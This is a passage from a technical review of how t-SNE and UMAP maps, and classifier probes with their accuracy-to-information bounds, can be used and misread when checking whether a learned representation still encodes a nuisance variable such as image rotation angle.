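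t-SNE maps can also show clusters when the data have essentially none. Bergam and colleagues prove that every stationary t-SNE map can come from a dataset arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, a set of points that are all equally far apart. When they changed the squared distances of a 200-point simplex by at most 1%, the maps looked completely different. This happens because the perplexity search narrows the kernel width until each point has the requested number of neighbours, even if those neighbours are only a fraction of a percent closer than the rest. The result matters in practice because distances between high-dimensional vectors tend to be nearly equal.

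With a fixed width, the opposite happens. Li and Mossel considered points drawn at random from the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly equidistant, and gave them all the same width. They proved that the map with the lowest loss puts almost all of them in one tiny ball. If the points were exactly equidistant, all the original similarities would be equal, so a perfect map would need equal distances between all points. With more than three points in a plane, this is possible only if they all coincide.

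A t-SNE run may also stop far from the lowest loss. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) found infinitely many different stationary maps for data with no preferred direction, such as one round cloud. Some of these maps show clusters that the cloud doesn't have. The main result relies on two unproved conjectures, and runs may never settle at some of these maps, but the result offers an explanation for the false clusters that people have long seen in simulations.

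### How clusters disappear

t-SNE can also hide clusters that are clearly present. In one of their simulations, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added a single point at the mean of all the others, and the clusters vanished from the map. A PCA plot of the same data barely changed. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

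The added point disrupts the map so much because it becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. With variance 1 in each direction, two points from the same Gaussian are about √4,000 = 63 apart, but each is only about √2,000 = 45 from the centre. If the two Gaussians are fairly close together, the overall mean is about as near. By a rough calculation, at perplexity 30 the added point gets about half of each point's neighbour probability. The kernel width that produces this split is too large for the small differences among the remaining distances to matter, so the other half is spread thinly over both clusters. In his slides on the paper, Bergam calls the added point a hub that "glues the clusters together".

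At a perplexity of 1, all the probability goes to the hub, and the map can lose all information about the clusters. Theorem 7 considers one dataset of equidistant points, with a silhouette score of 0, and another of two clusters, with a score of 0.42. Adding one suitable point to each dataset gives them the same stationary maps. Nobody uses a perplexity of 1 for a real map, so the simulations at ordinary settings matter more here than the theorem.

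Bergam and colleagues repeated the attack on 2,225 BBC News articles in five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. They added 220 points, about 10% of the data, made by averaging cluster centres with randomly chosen articles. The silhouette score of the original articles on the map, grouped by topic, fell by about half. They designed these points to damage the map, and a set of digit images would contain such points only by accident. But any inputs whose representations lie close to the overall average could act as hubs.

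Points far away from the rest have much less effect on the clusters. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles did not degrade the topics on the map. However, the map doesn't show how extreme the outliers are. Because even an outlier's similarities add up to more than 1/(2n), t-SNE pulls it towards some of the other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that on a large stationary map the gap around one outlying point can be at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, and in practice they rarely saw more than 0.2 times. In a sample of 5,050 card transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. A rare nuisance value, such as one faulty camera among many, could be mixed in with the rest in the same way.

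Clusters can vanish from the map without any added points. Yang and colleagues collected five real datasets in which the similarities that t-SNE uses, p_ij, are high within clusters and low between them. The datasets range from 58,000 space shuttle measurements to 11 million simulated particle collisions. Three of the t-SNE maps each showed a single diamond full of tiny groups. The other two showed a ball and what Yang and colleagues call a hairball.

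On the three smallest datasets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two improved optimisation methods. The new optimisers usually reached a lower loss, but the maps were no clearer. Another method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly even though its maps had a higher t-SNE loss. This suggests that the problem is the loss itself and running t-SNE for longer won't help. However, Yang and colleagues looked for visible gaps between groups, as one would without labels. Colouring the points by angle gives more information, because colours can form regions even on a map with no gaps.

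### Limits that apply to any flat map

Some distortion is unavoidable with any mapping method. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, describe data by a graph that links each pair of neighbouring points. In the strict version of their definition, a map preserves the graph if, for some single cut-off distance, every linked pair is closer together than the cut-off and every other pair is not.

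A hub shows why a plane can fail. Its neighbours must all lie within the cut-off distance of the hub, but at least that far from one another if they aren't neighbours themselves. A plane has room for only five such points, while the hub in the simulation had about 400. Snoeck and colleagues prove that for more than 82 points, all but a tiny fraction of possible graphs need a dimension of at least

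log(n/4) / log 64.

This grows without limit as n increases, and looser versions that allow some overlap between neighbours and non-neighbours show the same kind of growth. They find similar growth for most graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, and for graphs with clusters.

The common summary of the theorem, that flat maps fail on almost all data, needs some qualification. For 10,000 points the formula gives a minimum of 1.9 dimensions, which doesn't exclude a plane. The formula covers very general kinds of space, and the limits for ordinary Euclidean space are much stronger. According to an older theorem that Snoeck and colleagues cite, almost all graphs with n points need at least n/15 dimensions, which is 67 for 1,000 points. But "almost all" here counts every possible graph equally, and most possible graphs look as if their connections were chosen at random.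 Neighbour relations in a trained representation are far more orderly, and simple structures such as loops and chains fit easily into a few dimensions. The distortion in a given map therefore has to be measured.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about such measurements at length, because t-SNE and a related method, UMAP, are standard tools for displaying the gene activity of single cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they share no cells. The average distances were consistently above 0.7, a value that corresponds to about 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

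In their best-known test, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any shape they chose, including an elephant, while keeping some of the original distances. They scored each map on how well it preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant-shaped map did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They concluded that the shapes in such maps are arbitrary and that the maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

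Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant-shaped embedding's scores but rejected the conclusion drawn from them. Both scores measure how well an embedding preserves distances, which t-SNE isn't designed to do. Lause et al. added four measures of how well it preserves neighbours and clusters, and applied all six to the same three datasets.

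| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between types and spread within them (Chari and Pachter's scores) | Similar to the elephant or worse | PCA best |
| Share of a cell's 10 map neighbours that have its type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Share of its 10 original neighbours that are still neighbours on the map | 15% to 40% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score of the cell types on the map | Higher by more than 0.3 | Lower |
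| Agreement between clusters found on the map and cell types | Higher by more than 0.25 | Lower |

The cell-type labels came from clustering the same data, so they might have favoured methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells with known types and got the same result.

Lause and colleagues are right that the elephant test doesn't show t-SNE maps to be arbitrary. A map on which more than 90% of neighbours share a cell type has kept some real structure. But their figures also confirm that most of a cell's exact neighbours change. The silhouette scores of the cell types were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. They take this as a sign that distances in many dimensions are a poor guide to cell types, but one would also expect higher scores from the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues proved.

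One factual disagreement remains over how well neighbours on the map predict a cell's label. Chari and Pachter found that they did so less well than neighbours in higher-dimensional versions of the data, while Lause and colleagues found similar or better accuracy on the map. The two teams used different datasets and numbers of neighbours, and Chari and Pachter's labels included drug treatments as well as cell types. The teams agree more on practical matters than their papers' titles suggest. Both say that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations. Lause and colleagues still recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, which people should then test in the original data.

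The high accuracy for cell types is only partly reassuring for someone checking an encoder. Cell type is usually the strongest pattern in these data, as the digit is in a representation trained to recognise digits. A nuisance that the encoder has mostly suppressed would be a weaker pattern within the types, and would depend on the fine neighbourhood structure that the maps tend to lose.

### Grouped and mixed colours

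t-SNE doesn't use the nuisance labels, so if a representation is independent of the angle, the positions on the map are too. The map may still break into false clusters, but each will contain all the colours in roughly equal shares. So if the colours group together more than they would by chance, the representation depends on the angle. This assumes that the starting positions didn't depend on the angle and that nobody picked the map for its colours. Recolouring the same map with shuffled angles shows how much grouping to expect by chance.

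Clean groups also show that the angle is highly predictable, since you can read it off a point's position. They don't show how far apart the angles are in the representation, and t-SNE can turn a faint pattern into a strong one. Chari and Pachter saw this with UMAP in cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb, after software had adjusted the data to remove differences between the two conditions. For each cell, they calculated the share of its neighbours that came from the same condition. In one version of the adjusted data the two conditions were well mixed, but they looked more separate on the map.

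The map of a second version of the same data had the opposite error, showing the two conditions as well mixed although some groups of cells were completely unmixed. Chari and Pachter also compared two methods for merging pancreas data from different laboratory techniques. Both mixed the cells to a similar degree, but one map suggested success and the other failure. They found similar distortions when they used t-SNE. A researcher who compared two encoders by their maps could likewise prefer one that had removed no more of the nuisance variable than the other.

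The positive theorems also do not justify concluding from mixed colours that the representation no longer encodes the angle. A mixed map would at most rule out compact, widely separated clusters in the representation, and only with the settings that the theorems require. For rotated digits, the natural clusters are the 50 combinations of ten digits and five angles. The guarantee from Arora and colleagues requires the number of clusters to be well below the fifth root of the number of points, so it would apply only to datasets of far more than 50⁵ (about 312 million) images.

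## How researchers choose and read these plots

Researchers often publish t-SNE maps for purposes that the method doesn't suit, and they seldom explain why they chose it. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers that map high-dimensional data and reports interviews with 20 researchers about how they work.

### A review of 136 papers

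Jeon and colleagues reviewed papers in visual analytics, a field that builds interactive graphics for exploring data. They searched its main journals and conferences from 2008 onwards, found 312 papers and kept the 136 within their scope. t-SNE appeared in 75 of these and UMAP in 31.

Two coders independently sorted the papers by method, by analytic task and by the reason given for choosing the method. Their initial agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

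κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.62 means they agreed on 81%. They settled their differences in three rounds of discussion.

Jeon and colleagues define misuse as applying a method to a task that depends on structure the method isn't designed to preserve. They used earlier benchmarks and user studies to draw up a table of which methods suit which tasks. They rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. They prefer PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS) for judging distances, cluster density and the separation of colour-coded classes. MDS arranges the points so that distances on the map match the original distances as closely as possible.

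By this standard, t-SNE had the most misuses and UMAP the highest rate of misuse. About half the uses of PCA and MDS also counted as misuse, so the label covers different kinds of error. For example, it includes using PCA to look for clusters, where the main danger is missing real clusters rather than seeing false ones.

Reporting was poor regardless of the task. In total, 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. One paper justified using t-SNE by calling it stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity is why different runs can produce different maps. Nearly all the papers omitted settings such as perplexity and the random seed, so readers can't tell whether a pattern depends on them. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern of misuse when they excluded papers published before two well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP, from 2016 and 2019.

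These percentages can't be applied to papers on invariant representations, which the review didn't sample. Jeon and colleagues suspect that misuse is even more common outside visual analytics, whose researchers ought to know these methods well. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, where they read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation was common. But they deliberately left out computer science, where most work on invariant representations appears, and PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in the fields they studied.

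### Separate colours and mixed colours

The task in the review closest to checking for a nuisance variable is judging how separate colour-coded classes are. Jeon and colleagues say this involves judging both how much the classes mix and how far apart they lie. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP show mixing well, but rate both as unsuitable for the task because the methods exaggerate the distance between classes.

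That objection doesn't apply to someone who checks only whether the colours are mixed. Separate groups for 0 and 45 degrees are evidence that the representation encodes the angle, whatever the size of the gap between them. A paper that made only this check could still count as misuse in the review, because the coding doesn't distinguish it from judging the size of the gap.

The objection does apply when a researcher compares degrees of separation, for example by arguing that a new encoder brings the angles closer together than an old one. The favourable rating for mixing also does not justify concluding that a nuisance is gone. Chari and Pachter's map of embryo cells, for example, was misleadingly mixed.

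Colours can also mix in an accurate plot of a representation that still encodes the nuisance. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example with six class labels. One class stood fairly well apart, but two others were mixed together, and so were the remaining three. An analysis of the links between neighbouring points suggested that the data themselves might have only three clusters. In such a case, knowing a point's cluster still narrows down its class. The same could happen with five rotation angles, with neighbouring angles overlapping and distant ones apart.

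PCA or MDS would make a faint nuisance harder to see than t-SNE does. Suppose the representations of two different 7s are 10 apart, and a difference in angle adds 1 to the squared distance. The distance then rises to √101, or about 10.05, a change of half a percent that no one would notice on an MDS map. A PCA plot may omit the angle, since an encoder trained to suppress it may keep a trace only in directions with little variance. t-SNE exaggerates some differences, which makes it a bad measure of distance but can help reveal such a trace.

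An advantage of PCA is that it is a linear projection, so if a straight line separates two colours on the plot, a flat boundary separates the same points in the full representation. Separated colours are therefore especially good evidence that the angle is present, but the angle may also be encoded in directions the plot drops, so mixed colours are especially weak evidence that it is absent.

### How accurately people read the maps

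In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested 60 people, mostly graduate students, on maps that twelve methods produced from eight datasets. Participants drew a line around the points they wanted to select. The table shows the precision of their selections, which is the share of selected points that belonged to the right class.

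| Task | Highest precision of any method | Average over the twelve methods |
|---|---|---|
| Find the clusters | 89% (UMAP) | 69% |
| Find the cluster that a marked point belongs to | 86% (UMAP) | 67% |
| Find the cluster nearest to a marked one | 44% (UMAP) | 32% |
| Find the densest cluster | 41% (t-SNLE, a linear variant of t-SNE) | 29% |

t-SNE came second in the first two tasks, with 85% in each. People could therefore pick out groups on a t-SNE map quite reliably, but with every method they did badly at judging which groups were close together in the original data.

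The conditions in Xia and colleagues' study favoured t-SNE. They chose datasets whose classes at least one method could visibly separate. They then asked 20 other students, who knew the number and size of the classes, to pick the best of five perplexities for each dataset. The students chose 5 for three datasets, 15 for two and 40 for three. Someone exploring unfamiliar data can't choose this way. The study also included no data without clusters, so it doesn't measure how often people see groups that aren't there. The points in the cluster-finding task were all grey, whereas colouring points by class directs attention to the classes.

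Jeon and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that methods like PCA help people compare distances between clusters more accurately, but its results were mixed. PCA's precision was 39%, significantly below UMAP's 44%, and Xia and colleagues rejected their own hypothesis that PCA would do best. PCA did have higher recall, the share of the correct cluster's points that people selected, at 74% against 54%. Other benchmarks that Jeon and colleagues cite also favour PCA and MDS for this task. But Jeon and colleagues' count of misuses depends on the suitability table, and user studies support at least this part of the table less strongly than they suggest.

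The most extensive judgements of colour-coded maps come from *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, 2013). Two trained coders rated how well each of 5,460 coloured classes was separated from the others in 816 plots of 75 datasets. The researchers had planned a user study, but a pilot with five people showed that the results depended much more on the data than on the person. They had also tried to replace human judgement with two leading automatic measures of class separation, but these disagreed strongly with the coders on half of the plots. A researcher who judges by eye that colours are well mixed could therefore get a different answer from a score, and should say which one the claim rests on.

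When classes don't separate in a two-dimensional plot, Sedlmair and colleagues recommend trying another dimension-reduction method before moving to three dimensions. This helps researchers looking for a leftover nuisance variable, because a single plot may miss a separation that exists. But it also lets researchers who hope to show that classes are separate keep trying methods until one produces the plot they want.

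### Choosing the map that looks best

People tend to prefer maps from methods that produce clear clusters. Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting User Preferences of Dimensionality Reduction Embedding Quality*, showed 54 people eight maps of the same image collection at a time and gave them 15 points to divide among the ones they liked. UMAP was the favourite overall, followed by t-SNE, with PCA and MDS further down. Depending on its settings, UMAP produced some of the most popular maps and some of the least popular. On average, 18.5% of the ratings went against the majority.

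The preference is partly justified. Xia and colleagues also asked their participants to rank the methods, and the ranking correlated at 0.73 with how precisely people had found clusters using each one. But *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study in which people tended to favour visually interesting maps over faithful ones. The bias was stronger when colours marked the classes and when people had less time to look. Both conditions apply to a reader who glances at a coloured t-SNE map in a paper.

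The five experiments in *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization* showed that people can judge class separation in the same scatterplot differently depending on which plots they saw before it. Papers on invariance often print an older encoder's t-SNE map beside the new encoder's, so seeing the first could affect how mixed the second appears.

The interviews by Jeon and colleagues show how such preferences can influence what gets published. Of 12 researchers who regularly use these methods, eight had tuned the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get an easily interpreted or visually pleasing map, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four of the 12 had changed settings without understanding their effects. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to a less familiar method, and some regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". Jeon and colleagues also interviewed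 eight specialists in these methods, who all agreed that misuse persists despite many published warnings. Two of them suggested that people have an inbuilt bias towards well-separated clusters. These samples are too small to establish how common the practices are.

The researchers in the interviews tuned their maps for separation, but the same settings can also be tuned for mixed colours. Suppose the encoder has kept some of the angle, and 90% of the maps one could draw would show the colours grouping. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of n maps looks mixed would be

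1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 10% for a single map, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. Five perplexities with ten seeds each already make fifty. Real maps of one representation resemble one another, so the true chance would rise more slowly, but it would still rise with every extra attempt. If the author also picks the old encoder's map for its distinct colour groups, the two choices together exaggerate the difference between the encoders.

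Readers can't detect this kind of selection when a paper prints one map without its settings. Researchers can prevent it if they fix the perplexities and seeds before colouring the points, use the same ones for both encoders, and publish every map. Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing settings with a quality score that suits the task, instead of by eye. One candidate is a pair of scores, Label-Trustworthiness and Label-Continuity, which, according to *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), compare how separated the classes are on the map with how separated they are in the data. With the rotation angles as the classes, Label-Continuity is low if the map separates the angles more than the representation does. Label-Trustworthiness is low if the map mixes angles that are well separated in the representation, which could make it look as if the representation no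 longer encodes the angle when it does.

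## How a probe is built and what its accuracy measures

Readers have to judge by eye whether the colours in a t-SNE map are mixed, while a probe provides a measurement. The probe is a classifier trained to predict each image's angle from its representation, and its accuracy is the share of new images whose angle it predicts correctly. That accuracy depends on how the researcher splits the data and what kind of classifier they train, and how to interpret it depends on what they compare it with.

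### Building and testing the probe

For the rotated digits, the procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the representation of every image. If the probe's training could change the encoder, it would teach the encoder to store the angle.
2. Split the data into training, validation and test parts by source image, so that all rotated copies of one handwritten 7 land in the same part.
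3. Standardise each coordinate of the representation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training part.
4. Train a linear probe and a nonlinear probe to predict the angle.
5. Use the validation part to choose the settings, such as the number of hidden units and the penalty on large weights.
6. Run the chosen probes once on the test part and report their accuracy with a confidence interval.

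The linear probe computes softmax(Az + b). Each angle's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of z plus a constant, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe puts one or more hidden layers between the representation and the scores.

If the researcher skips step 2 and splits the images at random, some copies of an image will usually be in the training part and others in the test part. With rotated copies, this can lower the accuracy rather than inflate it. Suppose an encoder's output changes only slightly as an image rotates, and four of an image's five copies are in the training part. The nearest training vectors to the fifth copy are then those four, and none of them has its angle. A probe that relies on close neighbours will get the fifth copy's angle wrong, even if the encoder kept it.

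Step 3 matters because the probe is trained with a penalty on large weights. If the angle is encoded in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 while the others have 1, the probe needs a weight 100 times as large to use it, and a penalty on squared weights becomes 10,000 times as large. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the same penalty has a different effect whenever the coordinates change. When they compare edited versions of a representation, they fit every probe in the same standardised coordinates, with one penalty chosen on validation data.

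The choice of coordinates also affects another use of linear probes. Some researchers erase the direction that a probe found, train a new probe, and repeat until the probes fail, counting the rounds. Jin and colleagues prove that a reversible change of coordinates, which loses no information, can raise this count from one to two. In their simulation, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs with the original coordinates and took at least two rounds in all 20 runs with each changed version. The count therefore doesn't measure how much of a variable an encoder has kept.

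Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) give a good example of step 5 in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest log loss on validation data, and took the final figure from separate test data.

### Chance levels and intervals

The chance level is the accuracy that a probe can reach without looking at the representation, by always guessing the most common class. With five equally common angles it is 0.20. If the representation is independent of the angle, every probe has an expected accuracy of exactly 0.20 on new images, no matter how powerful it is. The observed accuracy will differ a little by luck. With 10,000 independent test images, its standard error is

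√(0.20 × 0.80 / 10,000) = 0.004,

so about 95% of such results fall between 0.192 and 0.208. An accuracy of 0.205 is compatible with a representation that holds nothing about the angle, while 0.22 is five standard errors too high. With only 500 test images, the standard error is 0.018 and 0.22 would be unremarkable.

This formula works for a test set of 10,000 different digits, each at one randomly chosen angle, but not for one that contains all five copies of each digit. With all five copies, if the encoder is perfectly invariant, the probe makes the same guess for each copy and is right exactly once, so its accuracy is always 0.20. To estimate the uncertainty for this kind of test set, the researcher can resample the source images with replacement many times, keeping each image's five copies together, and see how much the accuracy varies.

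Choosing the best probe by its test accuracy also invalidates the interval. If 50 useless probes made unrelated guesses on 10,000 images, the best would score about 0.209 on average, just above the range where a single guessing probe usually falls. The interval accounts only for the random choice of test images. Retraining the probe from several random starting points shows how much its accuracy varies between training runs.

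When the nuisance variable is unbalanced, the chance level is higher, and a probe may do no better than chance even if the representation contains information about the variable. Suppose 80% of the images are upright and 20% are turned. The encoder outputs code A for half of the images, all of them upright, and code B for the other half, of which 60% are upright. "Upright" is the best guess for both codes, so even the best possible probe is only 80% accurate, the same as chance. But the code still contains 0.24 bits of information about the angle, because a turned image never gets code A.

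Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on upright and turned images, reveals the dependence. A probe that predicts "turned" for every image with code B correctly classifies 62.5% of the upright images and all of the turned ones. Its balanced accuracy is 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers who rotate the images themselves can avoid the problem by using every angle equally often.

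Log loss can also measure how well a probe predicts. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, score a probe by how much it reduces the loss compared with the best constant prediction. In the example, the loss falls from 0.72 to 0.49 bits. They can also divide this reduction by the constant prediction's loss, which gives the share of variance explained when the variable is continuous and the loss is squared error. Their formula fits and scores the probe on the same samples, so a flexible probe could get a positive score by memorising them. A test for a leftover nuisance variable therefore needs to score the probe on held-out data.

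### Probing a continuous angle

When objects are photographed from all sides, a probe that predicts the viewing angle directly in degrees will go wrong where the scale wraps from 360 back to 0. Views at 359 degrees and 1 degree differ by only 2 degrees, but ordinary regression counts a prediction of 1 for a true value of 359 as an error of 358.

A linear probe that predicts an angle in degrees can look poor even when the encoder has kept the angle perfectly. If the representation is just the cosine and sine of the angle, and the angles are spread evenly around the circle, the probe explains only 6/π², or 61%, of the variance, with a root-mean-square error of 65 degrees. The error arises because the angle jumps from 360 back to 0, and a weighted sum of a cosine and a sine cannot reproduce that jump.

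The solution is to train a probe with two outputs, ŝ for the sine and ĉ for the cosine, and convert them back into an angle:

θ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ),

error = min(|θ̂ − θ|, 360° − |θ̂ − θ|).

In the example, this probe has no error. If the angles are evenly spread around the circle, any constant guess is off by 90 degrees on average, which is the chance level. Digits rotated between −45 and 45 degrees don't reach the wrap-around, so ordinary regression is adequate for them. Always guessing 0 for the five angles used earlier gives an average error of 27 degrees.

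*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a convenient way to report such errors. It compares a probe's error with the average error of ten probes trained on randomly shuffled targets:

probe error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error).

If the probe's angular error is 60 degrees and the control's is 90, the reduction is 0.33. A value of 0 means no improvement on the control, and 1 means perfect prediction.

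Average angular error can miss what a representation encodes about symmetrical objects. If an object looks the same from the front and the back, its representation may reveal the angle only up to a half-turn. A probe that picks one of the two possible angles at random is right half the time and off by 180 degrees otherwise. Its average error is 90 degrees, the same as chance, even though the representation narrows the angle to two values. Training the probe to predict the sine and cosine of twice the angle detects this information, because a half-turn doesn't change them. Another option is to divide the circle into sectors and train a classifier with log loss.

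### From accuracy to bits

An accuracy above chance shows that the representation holds some information about the angle, and Fano's inequality gives the least it can hold. The argument starts with someone who knows only the probe's guess and wants to know the true angle. They first need to know whether the guess is right. If the probe's error rate is e, this takes on average

H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

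bits. If the guess is wrong, they still need to know which of the other K − 1 angles is correct, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The uncertainty left after seeing the guess is therefore at most H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1), as *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) states the result.

The probe computes its guess from the representation, so the guess can't hold more information about the angle than the representation does. This is the data-processing inequality. With five equally common angles, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 5, or 2.322 bits, and log₂(K − 1) is 2. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty gives

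I(Z;N) ≥ 2.322 − H₂(e) − 2e.

Published studies of rotated images report probe accuracies such as 0.338 and 0.586. The table shows what these and some other values would imply for five equally common angles.

| Probe accuracy | Most uncertainty that can remain (bits) | Least information in the representation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 2.322 | 0 |
| 0.338 | 2.247 | 0.075 |
| 0.586 | 1.807 | 0.515 |
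| 0.800 | 1.122 | 1.200 |
| 1.000 | 0 | 2.322 |

In the first row, the lower limit is zero, so the accuracy implies nothing about how much information the representation holds. The limits in the other rows assume that the accuracy is exact. With 10,000 independent test images, a 95% interval around an accuracy of 0.338 starts at about 0.329, which reduces the lower limit from 0.075 bits to 0.066.

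Many textbooks and Scarlett and Cevher (2019), *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a simpler version of the inequality that replaces H₂(e) with its maximum of 1 bit and log₂(K − 1) with log₂ K. For five angles, the lower limit is then 2.322 times the accuracy, minus 1. This is only 0.36 bits at an accuracy of 0.586, and it is negative and therefore useless at 0.338, so the exact version is worth the extra calculation for weak probes.

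Even the exact version can greatly understate the information. An encoder might record how far a digit is turned but not in which direction, so that 45 and −45 degrees get the same code, as do 22.5 and −22.5. The best possible probe identifies the upright digits and guesses right for half of the others, for an accuracy of 0.60. Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 0.55 bits, but the code holds 1.52 bits about the angle.

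Log loss does better in this case. Pimentel and colleagues use the limit

I(Z;N) ≥ H(N) − (the probe's expected log loss on new data).

The probe is certain about the upright digits. For every other digit, it gives two angles a probability of 50% each, so its average loss is 0.80 bits. Subtracting this from 2.32 bits gives the full 1.52 bits. Readers can therefore calculate a second lower bound, often a higher one, when a paper reports the held-out log loss alongside the accuracy.

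### Why a probe gives no upper limit

The information that a probe misses is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the angles and the ones the probe gives, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true probabilities. Some inequalities turn accuracy into an upper limit on information, but *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) points out that they can fail for classifiers other than the best possible one, whereas Fano's inequality holds for all classifiers. With five balanced angles, an accuracy of 0.20 from the best possible probe would prove that the representation is independent of the angle, but a researcher has only the best probe they managed to train.

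More data doesn't solve the problem unless we make assumptions about the encoder. Suppose two encoders each output the digit and a serial number between one and a trillion. The first draws the serial number at random. The second uses a secret table that randomly assigns each serial number to one of the five angles, and it draws a number assigned to the image's angle. The second representation determines the angle, so it holds 2.32 bits of information about it, while the first holds none.

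Among 20,000 images, the chance that any serial number occurs twice is about 0.02%. Without repeats, the serial numbers in the training data don't help predict the angles of the test images, and nobody without the table can tell the two encoders' data apart. Any method that reliably computes a correct upper limit for the second encoder must therefore almost always give 2.32 bits for the first one too. That limit is useless, because no representation can hold more than 2.32 bits about five angles.

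McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use a similar argument about unrepeated samples to prove that no method that is reliable for every distribution can usually certify a lower bound on mutual information above about 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples (one nat is 1.44 bits). For 10,000 samples, the ceiling is 34 bits. This is a serious obstacle to measuring hundreds of bits, but it is far above the maximum of 2.32 bits for five angles.

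A trained encoder is unlikely to use a secret table, but a probe can fail under milder assumptions too. *An Impossibility Result for High Dimensional Supervised Learning* (2013) finds that even if each class follows a Gaussian distribution with unknown parameters, the worst-case error of any learner can approach that of a coin toss when there are many dimensions and few samples. *F-BLEAU* (2019), which is about measuring how much secret information a system leaks, notes that no estimator can converge faster than all others for every distribution, so no probe is universally best. Jin and colleagues accordingly treat the failure of a finite probe "only as evidence about the stated protocol, never as proof of independence".

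Upper limits are possible for usable information, the quantity I_V that counts only what a chosen family of probes V can extract. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, its true value differs from the value measured on n samples by at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / n).

R measures how well the family can fit random noise, and B limits the size of the log probabilities. If the probes never give an angle a probability below 1%, B is ln 100, or 4.6. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 images, the second term alone is 0.33 bits, and reducing it to 0.01 bits would take more than ten million images. The guarantee is conservative and applies only to the chosen family.

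### Weak and strong probes

A weak probe can fail to predict the angle from a representation even when a slightly stronger probe predicts it perfectly. Suppose an encoder outputs 0 for upright digits and either −1 or 1, with equal probability, for turned ones. The average output is 0 for both groups, so with enough data, logistic regression, the usual linear probe, assigns every image a 50% chance of being turned. A single threshold at 0.5 would classify 75% of the images correctly, and a probe with a hidden layer can use two thresholds to classify them all correctly.

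Jin and colleagues distinguish several degrees to which a nuisance variable can be removed from a representation. In the weakest, the representation has the same average for every value of the variable. Whether one trained probe fails to predict the variable depends on the probe's loss function and the sample. A stronger condition is that every linear classifier fails, and independence between the representation and the variable is stronger still. Papers that report a linear probe at chance have often shown only one of the weaker degrees of removal.

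The usual objection to strong probes comes from research on language models, where people probe word representations for grammatical properties. A strong probe might learn the grammar itself instead of finding it in the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with a control task. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

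They applied this to ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the surrounding sentence. The table shows percentages for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

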